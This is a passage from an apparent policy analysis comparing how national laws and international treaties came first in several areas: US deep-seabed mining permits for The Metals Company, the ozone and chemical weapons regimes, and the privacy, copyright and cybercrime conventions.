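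On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which made American leadership in seabed minerals a policy goal and directed NOAA to speed up its reviews. He also asked officials to study a way of sharing benefits with other countries, an idea similar to the common heritage principle. The company applied for a commercial permit five days later. NOAA proposed new procedures in July and issued the final rule on 21 January 2026. Companies used to obtain an exploration licence first and a mining permit later, but they can now apply for both together, and NOAA can review them in one process.

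The company announced the next day that it had used the new procedure, although NOAA dates the application to 6 February, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). The application covers about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Latvia. The April 2025 version covered about 25,000, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). That matches the size of the block NORI had studied most closely under its ISA contract.

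NOAA found the application complete on 28 April 2026, according to the trade magazine WorkBoat. NOAA's official notice of 19 August, *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), opened 60 days of public comment and set a hearing for 13 October. In November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December. The company's shares rose 13 per cent that morning. NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

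The December decision concerns certification, which does not yet allow mining. To certify an application, NOAA must find that the company has the money, the technology and an adequate plan. It would then have to write an environmental impact statement and take further public comments before deciding on the licence and permit. The company had earlier forecast that the whole process would end by the first quarter of 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. That now looks optimistic, unless NOAA completes the statement unusually quickly.

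The company's second application, for exploration only, is further along and covers about 122,000 square kilometres. NOAA certified it on 26 May 2026, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Permit Applications and Consultation Requests* (2026). The agency began preparing an impact statement in August. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the material behind the certification. At least three other companies have applied to explore under the 1980 Act.

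The United States has a seabed law, an agency that has been formally responsible for it for 46 years, and a queue of applicants, but it has never regulated a seabed mine. When NOAA's fisheries service reviewed The Metals Company's exploration applications in September 2025, it found no legal defect and supported certification, but it called baseline data in the region "extremely limited". The company had collected such data for only part of one of its two areas. NOAA at least has a rule written for the right activity, whereas aviation officials in 1982 tried to regulate a private rocket with a rule meant for hobbyists. But passing the law early did not keep its contents current. The company's plans for environmental studies relied on technical guidance that NOAA issued in 1981, and the fisheries service pointed out that both the instruments and the list of protected species had changed since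 then.

The company and Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor, have meanwhile cut the estimated cost of reaching first production from about $800 million to $300 million, according to Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*. They aim to bring up one million tonnes of nodules in the first year. The company also points to modelling in which most of the sediment its machines stir up settles within ten metres of their tracks. This result matters a good deal for the environmental review, but it comes from the company, which has the most to gain from it.

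The US government has opened another route within American waters, where a different law applies and the ISA has no role. In November 2026 it awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration there (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 127,000 square kilometres.

### May a non-party license mining in the Area?

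The United States argues that the ISA's exclusive control over the Area does not bind it because it never joined the Convention. Before 1982 states generally accepted that the high seas were open to all, and Reagan declared in 1983 that seabed mining remained a lawful exercise of that freedom. On this view, as in the argument for lunar mining, a miner would own the nodules it lifts but not the seabed. Nor does the 1970 declaration change this, because it was not binding and anticipated a generally agreed treaty.

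Critics answer that the ban on mining outside the ISA has become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. They note that no state voted against the 1970 declaration, that the ISA has more than 170 members, and that no state has ever mined the Area on its own authority. Nearly all the industrial countries that passed their own laws in the early 1980s have since joined the Convention and moved their companies' claims into the ISA's system.

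American lawyers reply that wide membership of a treaty does not by itself create customary law, especially when a state with one of the largest interests in the subject has stayed out. They add that even if a customary rule did form, a state that objected openly and consistently while it was forming is generally exempt. The United States built a strong record of objection to the ISA's control with the 1980 Act, its vote against the Convention and the 1984 licences. The record is weaker after 1994, when the United States signed an agreement that dealt with its main complaints and sat in the ISA as a provisional member.

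That signature provides another argument against the permits. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, and licensing a mine outside the ISA could plausibly defeat the purpose of the 1994 Agreement. But the Senate has not voted on the agreement in 32 years, which makes the signature a weak basis for so demanding a duty, and the executive order suggests that the government no longer intends to join. The government could remove the difficulty by sending the UN a short letter saying so.

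Mathlouthi (2026), a law scholar in Saudi Arabia, leaves aside the question of ownership and asks which pollution duties bind a non-party that mines the Area. The article concludes that the Convention's environmental obligations are separable from its rules on who may mine. It finds that duties to prevent pollution, supervise carefully and assess environmental impact in advance bind the United States as customary law, partly because of its own practice and its membership of the 1958 High Seas Convention. Sediment plumes from a licensed block can also drift into a neighbouring block that another country's contractor holds from the ISA. Leaving the ISA would therefore increase American responsibility, because no international agency would share the supervision.

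This argument is easier to accept than the claim that the United States is not allowed to license mining at all, but it would have less effect on the permits. The 1980 Act already requires an impact statement, so the dispute would mostly be about the quality of that statement.

The United States has a much stronger argument that the Convention does not bind it than that its permits have legal force abroad. Under the 1980 Act, a permit excludes only other Americans and citizens of states that have mutual recognition arrangements with the United States. A Chinese or Indian company with an ISA contract would have no reason to respect an American permit. Article 137 of the Convention also bars the parties from recognizing mineral rights acquired outside Part XI, so a buyer in a member state might not have clear title to the metal.

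The Metals Company depends on states that are party to the Law of the Sea Convention. Allseas works from Switzerland, which is a party. The company is considering a plant in Japan, another party, to process its first nodules, and Japan's government plans to finance up to half of the changes the plant needs. If Japan accepts the nodules, it will probably have to explain how this fits with Article 137. Its decision to accept or refuse them would also be evidence for or against the American view. The outcome of the disagreement may therefore depend less on American practice than on whether a few industrial members of the ISA are willing to buy the nodules or the metals made from them.

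The ISA can act more directly against NORI and TOML, which still hold its exploration contracts. In March, Greenpeace (2026) asked it to investigate how far the two companies were involved in their sister company's American application, and to enforce the contracts if the companies had broken them. The ISA had already begun to examine contractors' compliance. NORI and TOML challenged the procedure in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which has issued provisional orders. In July 2026, delegates also discussed asking the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. The chamber's last advisory opinion led Nauru and Tonga to write laws, but both had joined the Convention and wanted protection from liability, whereas the United States has not joined and is not seeking that protection.

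## Ozone and chemical weapons since 1978: two comparison cases

Most states accepted the international rules on space companies and biological weapons before they had laws of their own, so neither case can show what those states would have done if they had legislated first. The treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons allow a rough comparison. The leading states restricted ozone-destroying chemicals at home years before they agreed on international limits. Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention joined it without a law to carry it out, but unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it provided for inspectors and explicitly required members to pass laws.

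### Aerosol bans before the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In March 1978 American agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. In 1980 the European Community adopted a milder rule that capped production capacity and required a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols.

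When international talks began in 1982, each side proposed its own national rule. The countries with aerosol bans wanted a worldwide aerosol ban, which would have cost them almost nothing. The Europeans wanted a worldwide cap on capacity, and their factories had capacity to spare. As a result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate on research and exchange information but did not limit any chemical. Regulating at home first had made agreement harder, because each side defended its existing rule.

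The national bans also did too little. World production of CFCs fell in the late 1970s but was growing again by the mid-1980s, as refrigeration, foam and electronics used more of them. The United States had restricted only the use that was easiest to replace.

Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Scientists had not yet established the cause, but in 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the main association of American producers and users changed position and backed international limits. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to force it to regulate further, and American firms feared limits that their European competitors would escape. This is the best evidence in the ozone case that having national rules before international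 ones helped, since the threat of further rules at home gave a powerful industry a reason to want a treaty.

An EPA analysis estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost, even if the United States acted alone. The American government therefore also had its own reason to push for limits, and it might have done so without the 1978 ban.

### How the parties tightened the protocol

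Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Each party had to freeze its consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level and cut it to half that level from 1998. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which officials can work out from customs records and the accounts of a few factories. Developing countries that consumed little CFC got ten more years to comply.

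The parties can tighten these limits in two ways. To add a chemical, they must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. To change the timetable for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

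The parties to the Montreal Protocol have so far agreed on every adjustment by consensus. In 1990 they decided that developed countries would stop using the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The seabed treaty also contained a formula, but no comparable way to correct it when the negotiators' forecasts proved wrong, so removing the formula took a new agreement.

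Trade limits gave other states a reason to join. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The parties later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape these limits by showing with data that it was meeting the protocol's targets. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and had started making its own CFCs, joined in 1992, and the trade limits seem to have been a large part of the reason. All 198 eligible states and other entities now belong to the protocol.

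### Paying for ozone offices

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987, partly because they would have had to pay for substitutes for chemicals that rich countries had used freely for decades. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which began operating in 1991 and pays the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the fund's spending.

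Most of the money goes to converting factories, but the Fund also pays for a national ozone unit in each country, usually a few officials who license imports, collect data and report it each year. The Fund regularly renews these "institutional strengthening" grants, and its committee approved them for 18 countries at one meeting in May 2014 (IISD 2014). UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has received over $900 million from the Fund since 1993, and its work includes supporting these offices and advising governments on their laws. The Fund thus provides all three parts of domestic capacity: legal help, agency salaries, and training for the customs officers and technicians who must recognize the chemicals.

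By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It had approved about $4.5 billion by the end of 2025 and reports 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption phased out, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Worldwide, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. In a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

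Most of these countries were international-first. They joined without an ozone law or an ozone office and still met the targets. Only the few rich states that started the process were national-first, so the protocol's success is weak evidence that every state should regulate at home before it signs.

In 2016, in Kigali, the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but warm the climate strongly. Countries again differed in whether national action or ratification came first. The United States passed a law limiting HFCs in December 2020 and ratified the amendment in 2022, while many developing countries ratified first and then received money for their plans to cut HFCs. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's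 *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The parties have no routine factory inspections and rely on reported data, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Measured emissions now also exceed reported ones for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging governments to share measurements voluntarily, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

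### A law for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy those they have. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that under Article VII, each member must pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty, including criminal penalties, and tell the treaty's organization what it has done. Each member must also set up a national authority. An Indian bill published by Indian Kanoon lists such an authority's duties, including collecting data from companies, checking declarations and coordinating visits by inspectors.

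Those inspectors belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to Wasil and colleagues, states modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members declare weapons, former weapons factories, and civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve and blister agents, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often produces in bulk. The OPCW then inspects a selection of the declared sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice, but none is known to have done so.

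The chemical industry helped design this system. Companies in several countries hosted trial inspections, and the main American trade association lobbied for the convention. Companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. American exporters also stood to lose sales if the Senate refused its consent, because the convention restricts trade in some listed chemicals with non-parties. The Senate consented in April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law eighteen months later, and American companies' first declarations were almost three years late. Britain passed its implementing law in 1996, before ratifying.

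Many governments took much longer. OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) counts the members whose laws covered the areas the OPCW considered essential for enforcement. The table's last row comes from OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which uses stricter criteria that members agreed in 2013, so it is not exactly comparable.

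| Date | Members | Members with full laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 145 | 39 | 27% |
| October 2003 | 154 | 51 | 33% |
| November 2004 | 166 | 52 | 31% |
| October 2005 | 174 | 59 | 34% |
| July 2025 | 193 | 130 | 67% |

In October 2003 OPCW's members adopted the *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). Each member still in default was to name a national authority, pass the necessary laws by November 2005 and submit the text of those laws. OPCW staff would help any government that asked. The plan included no penalty, although members promised to consider "any appropriate measures" if a government missed the deadline.

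The plan produced many more drafts than laws. The OPCW helped 107 governments and made 65 visits, and the number of draft laws it had proposed or commented on rose from 36 to 152. But the number of members with full laws rose by only eight in two years, after rising by twelve in the year before the plan. The share of members with full laws hardly changed, partly because twenty states had joined in the meantime and few of them had laws ready. About two thirds of members missed the deadline. Some governments lacked experienced drafters, while others were dealing with wars, elections or more urgent bills.

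The drafts probably helped later, since the number of members with full laws more than doubled over the next twenty years. The plan cannot explain all of that increase, because UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted six months after it, required many of the same laws. By July 2025, another 36 members had partial laws and 27 had reported none. Only nine of those 27 answered that year's questionnaire. All but one of the 193 members had named a national authority, so some of these authorities have no statute to apply.

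The record on the weapons themselves is much better. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023 under OPCW supervision. By August 2025 the organization had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, and members had destroyed 74 former weapons factories and converted 23 to peaceful use, according to UNIDIR (2026). These results required inspectors and money from a few governments but did not depend on laws in the other 180 or so.

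### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared its stocks, and ships carried them abroad for destruction in 2014. But President Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

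OPCW staff had doubted Syria's declaration from the start. They raised 26 problems with it, of which only seven had been resolved by 2026. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look further. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that its teams found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions in May 2026. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs in August.

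Assad's government had the specialists and equipment to comply but chose not to. The new government cooperates, but the OPCW found that it lacks protective equipment, trained staff and transport. Syria's ambassador doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, the world's largest, in 2017. In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman died that July after her partner found a discarded bottle of the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 German doctors treated the opposition leader Alexei Navalny for poisoning with a similar agent. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later five European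 governments announced that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). They reported a breach to the OPCW and said they were concerned that Russia had kept some of its weapons (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026). Russia denies all these accusations.

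The convention also bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use them. OPCW laboratories have confirmed tear gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine in three reports since 2024. The organization did not try to establish who had used it, as The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024) notes of the first report. Ukraine counts more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian chemical munitions. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). The members can evidently penalize Russia politically, but not severely enough so far to change its policy.

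As in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the governments themselves broke the rule, so a national law would hardly have stopped them. But the inspectors helped by verifying the destruction of the stocks Syria declared and keeping a list of discrepancies that showed a later government and its visitors where to look.

### What else differed

Besides the order of their rules, the two treaties differ in several ways that could explain their results.

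| | Ozone | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Money for poorer members | A separate fund, with about $4.5 billion approved | Training and legal advice from the OPCW's ordinary budget and donations |
| Checks | Yearly data and measurements of the air | Declarations and inspections of declared sites |
| Industry | Opposed limits, then backed them from 1986 | Backed the convention and hosted trial inspections |
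| Firms to regulate | Perhaps two dozen CFC makers, and many thousands of users | Roughly 5,000 declared plants, and traders in many more countries |

Funding most plausibly explains why chemical weapons laws lagged. The same ministries, short of drafters and money, often faced both treaties at once. For ozone they had salaried officials whose job included drafting rules, while for chemical weapons they had workshops and occasional visits. Small countries also had less reason to hurry on chemical weapons, since they have refrigerators to regulate but may have no chemical plant. OPCW funding is also shrinking in places. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

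The number of firms probably mattered most at the start. Governments could control CFCs at the source by dealing with a few companies, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. Many more companies handle a chemical such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both ink and mustard gas, so governments need customs controls and company records even if they never had a weapons programme. Industry support explains little of the difference between the treaties, because both had it by the time states signed.

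The ozone treaty probably did better than the chemical weapons treaty because its violators had weaker motives to cheat. Inspection cannot explain the difference, since the chemical weapons treaty had inspectors and its breaches were worse. An illegal CFC maker saves some money, and its government has little reason to protect it once foreign scientists find the gas. A government that hides nerve agents may believe that its survival depends on them, and instruments in other countries cannot detect an agent sealed in a shell.

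The next few years should provide some evidence on whether the Fund's money was decisive. The protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The leftover suggests that countries could not spend all their money, so the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is about right and the money was decisive, poorer countries should start to miss their HFC targets, even though nearly all of them already have an ozone office.

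## The internet since 1980: treaties on privacy, copyright and cybercrime

The treaties on privacy, copyright and cybercrime mainly require countries to pass national laws. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties rely on customs officers, who can stop CFCs and mustard gas ingredients at a border but not a customer database, a pirated song or a computer virus. So a government that wants to act against misuse of data, music or software abroad needs other countries to have similar laws and officials who can apply them.

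National and international rules came in a different order in each field. Several European countries had privacy laws before there was a privacy treaty. American officials used a copyright treaty to get a law that Congress had not passed. The cybercrime treaty listed offences that rich countries already punished, and many other countries copied it without joining.

### Privacy: a treaty that set a deadline for the law

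Governments began to keep records on computers in the 1960s, and critics feared that officials would combine files on tax, health and crime. The West German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. It required anyone keeping a computer register of people to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. By 1979 West Germany, France, Denmark, Norway, Austria and Luxembourg had laws as well.

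A company could get round these laws by sending its files to a country without them, so some governments restricted exports of data. American officials suspected the Europeans of protecting their own computer industries. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, took up the dispute, and in September 1980 its members adopted nonbinding privacy guidelines. Under the guidelines, organizations should tell people why they collect data, use the data only for that purpose unless the person consents or a law allows more, and let people see and correct their records. The United States accepted the guidelines, but as of 2025 Congress had not passed a general privacy law for companies.

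The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, wrote similar principles into a binding treaty, known as Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981. Under Article 12, a party generally may not block data flows to another party on privacy grounds, but it may block flows to other countries. Governments therefore had a commercial reason to join. Britain passed its first data protection act in 1984 largely because ministers feared that other countries would stop sending data to British firms.

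Article 4 requires each party to take "the necessary measures in its domestic law" to give effect to the convention's principles. Unlike Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, it sets a deadline, the day the convention takes effect for that state, so a party without a law is in breach from that day. The drafters explained that they did not mean the convention to be self-executing, so even in a monist country ratification alone would not be enough.

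Article 4 in effect requires states to pass a national law before joining the convention, and some governments followed that order. Italy's parliament approved the convention in 1989, but the government did not complete ratification until 1997, a few months after Italy passed a privacy law. Turkey signed the convention the day it opened for signature in 1981 and ratified it in 2016, within weeks of passing its own privacy law.

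Spain ratified the convention in 1984 and was bound by it from October 1985, but its parliament did not pass the required law until 1992. In 1986 a Spanish citizen asked the authorities what computer files they held on him and got no answer. The Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in 1993, using the convention to interpret a short clause on computers in the Spanish constitution. The breach had no other consequence for Spain, since the convention provided for no inspections or penalties.

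Article 4 probably made hollow commitments rarer, but it also slowed the growth of membership. In 1981 the European Commission advised the members of the European Community to ratify by the end of 1982. By the middle of 1990 only seven of the twelve members, including Spain, had done so. The Commission then proposed a law of its own, which became the Data Protection Directive of 1995.

The directive repeated the 1981 convention's principles and added a requirement that each member state set up an independent authority with investigative powers to enforce them. Companies could send personal data outside the EU only to countries with an "adequate" level of protection, subject to some exceptions, and the Commission could decide which countries qualified. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept these rules and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent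 of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Who spread the privacy laws?

The number of countries with a privacy law rose from seven in 1980 to 172 by March 2025, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* by the Australian law professor Greenleaf. Greenleaf's earlier counts were 76 in 2011, 109 in 2015 and 145 in early 2021. Countries have adopted their first privacy law at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020.

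The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counts fewer countries with data privacy laws than Greenleaf does. Its *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* gives 120 in 2017 and 137 in 2024. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey give a later IAPP total in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. The counts differ partly because Greenleaf includes laws that have been enacted but are not yet in effect, as well as some self-governing territories, while the IAPP's 144 covers laws in effect. Both counts have risen steadily, but few countries are now left without such a law. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones.

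Convention 108 can directly explain only a small part of this growth. It had 55 parties in 2025, less than a third of Greenleaf's total. Eight of them are outside Europe: Uruguay, Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco. All eight had passed a privacy law years before they joined, as one would expect from Article 4. Joining came too late to have caused those laws, and may have served mainly to show foreign governments that the laws were respectable.

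Market pressure from the EU fits the timing better. Most countries passed their privacy laws after the 1995 directive, when access to European customer data began to depend on a country's own law. Japan set up an independent privacy regulator in 2016, obtained the Commission's approval in 2019 and has never joined the convention. South Korea also strengthened its regulator before the Commission approved it in 2021.

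But the Commission had approved only about fifteen countries and territories by 2025, so more than a hundred countries passed privacy laws without getting its approval. Some may have hoped for it. Others were probably responding to their own scandals, to regional agreements in Africa and Asia, or to the convenience of adapting a finished text. A country with a large enough economy can evidently resist the pressure to pass a general privacy law. The United States obtained special arrangements for its companies without one, although the EU's top court struck down two of these arrangements, in 2015 and 2020.

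The convention had more influence on what the laws contain. The 1995 directive states that its principles give substance to and amplify those of Convention 108, and later legislators copied the directive and the GDPR. Much of the laws' content therefore seems to come from the treaty, although the EU seems to have been the main reason countries acted. Under the GDPR, the Commission also considers whether a country belongs to the convention when it decides whether that country's data protection is adequate, which may explain why the non-European countries began joining only in 2013.

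To correct the convention's lack of checks, the parties adopted a protocol in 2018, known as Convention 108+, that would let a committee evaluate whether each party's law works in practice. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was still a few short in 2025.

### Copyright: a law by way of Geneva

By the mid-1990s anyone with a computer could make perfect copies of a song or film, and publishers planned to lock their products with passwords and encryption. Record companies and film studios wanted the law to protect these locks. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, traced how they got that protection in *The U.S. Digital Agenda at WIPO* (1997). WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright.

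In September 1995 a Clinton administration working group under Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, published proposals for copyright online. Under the proposals, copyright owners would control even the temporary copies that a computer makes in its memory when it displays a page. Internet providers would be liable for their customers' infringements, and the law would ban devices whose main purpose or effect was to defeat digital locks. Bills with several of these ideas went to Congress, but telephone companies, internet providers, libraries, universities and electronics makers opposed them, and the bills had stalled by the middle of 1996.

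Lehman also led the American delegation at WIPO, where governments were negotiating additions to the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention of 1886. He took much the same proposals there. If other governments had written them into a treaty, the administration could have told Congress that the country needed to pass them to meet an international standard. Critics call this tactic policy laundering.

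At the conference in December 1996 the Americans got much less than they had asked for. Many of the firms that had opposed the bills in Washington sent lobbyists to Geneva, and some delegations from Africa and Asia shared their concerns. Delegates dropped the clause on temporary copies and put off a separate treaty on databases. They also agreed that merely providing the physical equipment for a transmission does not count as communicating a work to the public, which helped internet providers. Samuelson concluded that the result was more balanced than the American proposals and closer to the traditions of American copyright law.

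The conference adopted two treaties on 20 December 1996, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and a companion treaty for performers and record producers. Article 11 of the Copyright Treaty requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of digital locks that restrict acts "not authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law". Delegates removed the draft's ban on circumvention devices, so the treaty does not mention them.

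Congress then had to decide what this clause required. One bill would have punished people only if they broke a lock to infringe copyright. Its supporters argued that the treaty required no more, since it did not cover uses that the law permits, such as quoting a film in a review. The administration and the studios replied that people break locks in private, where nobody can catch them, so a remedy could be effective only if the law also stopped the sale of tools for breaking locks. This is a plausible reading of "effective", but the delegates in Geneva had considered a ban on such tools and left it out.

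The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 gave the studios most of what they wanted. It bans breaking a lock that controls access to a work, generally even if the person does not then infringe copyright. It also bans trade in tools designed for breaking locks. A first offence committed for profit can bring up to five years in prison. The Act has detailed exceptions for security testing, encryption research and other purposes, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones. The Act also protects internet providers from liability for their customers' copying if they follow certain procedures, such as removing material after a complaint. That protection removed much of the opposition that had stopped the earlier bills.

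The European Union turned the same clause into a different detailed rule in its 2001 directive on copyright. Article 6 requires member states to ban both breaking digital locks and trading in tools for breaking them. It also requires them to ensure that some users, such as libraries and disabled people, can still benefit from exceptions to copyright if publishers do not arrange this voluntarily. Only Greece and Denmark changed their laws by the December 2002 deadline. The EU and most of its members ratified the two WIPO treaties together in December 2009.

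India's law shows how little the treaty strictly required. Passed in 2012, it punishes people for breaking a digital lock only if they intend to infringe copyright, much like the bill that failed in Washington, and India joined the treaties in 2018. Canada signed in 1997, debated digital locks through several failed bills, and in 2012 passed a stricter law close to the American one. The United States meanwhile wrote its own version into trade agreements with Singapore, Australia and other countries, which accepted obligations far more specific than the treaty's.

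The treaty clearly drove national law here. The American bills were stuck before it and passed within two years of it, and the EU's directive lists carrying out the treaties among its purposes. But the American officials who wanted the law had also proposed the treaty, so it helped the administration overcome its own legislature rather than changing the administration's mind. Neither the hopeful nor the sceptical account of early rules covers this use of a treaty. Moving the argument to Geneva may have given the people affected by the rule less say in it, though in this case their lobbyists went there too.

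The early date did matter in one respect, because legislators protected digital locks before they knew how people would use them. The conference took place three years before Napster, the first popular service for sharing music files. In July 2001 American police arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who was in Las Vegas to give a talk, because his employer sold a program that removed the locks on electronic books. The program was legal in Russia, which had not joined the treaty. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Sklyarov, and a jury acquitted his employer.

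### What the Budapest Convention requires

In May 2000 an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" spread a computer worm to millions of machines within days. Investigators traced it to a student in Manila, Onel de Guzman. The Philippines had no law against releasing a computer virus, so prosecutors had to drop the case, and no other country could easily extradite him for an act that was not a crime there.

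The Council of Europe had been drafting a treaty on this problem since 1997. Several of its members already had laws against hacking, including West Germany from 1986 and Britain from 1990, and Congress had passed the main American one in 1984 and widened it in 1986. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001, and most people call it the Budapest Convention. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa had helped to write it as observers. The convention requires each party to make these acts crimes when someone commits them intentionally and without right:

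- gaining access to a computer system;
- intercepting private transmissions of data;
- damaging, deleting or altering data;
- seriously hindering the working of a computer system;
- making, selling or obtaining tools or passwords in order to commit any of these offences;
- forgery and fraud by means of a computer;
- producing or distributing child sexual abuse material through a computer system;
- infringing copyright wilfully and on a commercial scale, as defined by the party's duties under other treaties, including the WIPO Copyright Treaty.

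The convention also requires parties to give their police and prosecutors powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, not only hacking. They must be able to order someone to preserve data quickly, for up to 90 days at a time, and to reveal enough about a message's route to trace it. They must be able to demand data from a person or an internet provider, and to search computers and copy what they find. They must also be able to collect traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when, in real time, and to intercept the content of messages in serious cases. Each party also runs a contact point that answers other countries' requests at any hour.

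Thirty states signed on the first day. The convention entered into force in July 2004 after five ratifications, by Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. The larger signatories took much longer to ratify.

| State (signed November 2001) | Ratified | Years after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | June 2002 | under 1 |
| France | January 2006 | 4 |
| United States | September 2006 | 5 |
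| Germany | March 2009 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | May 2011 | 9½ |
| Japan | July 2012 | 10½ |
| Canada | July 2015 | 13½ |
| Sweden | April 2021 | 19½ |
| South Africa | not by May 2026 | more than 24 |

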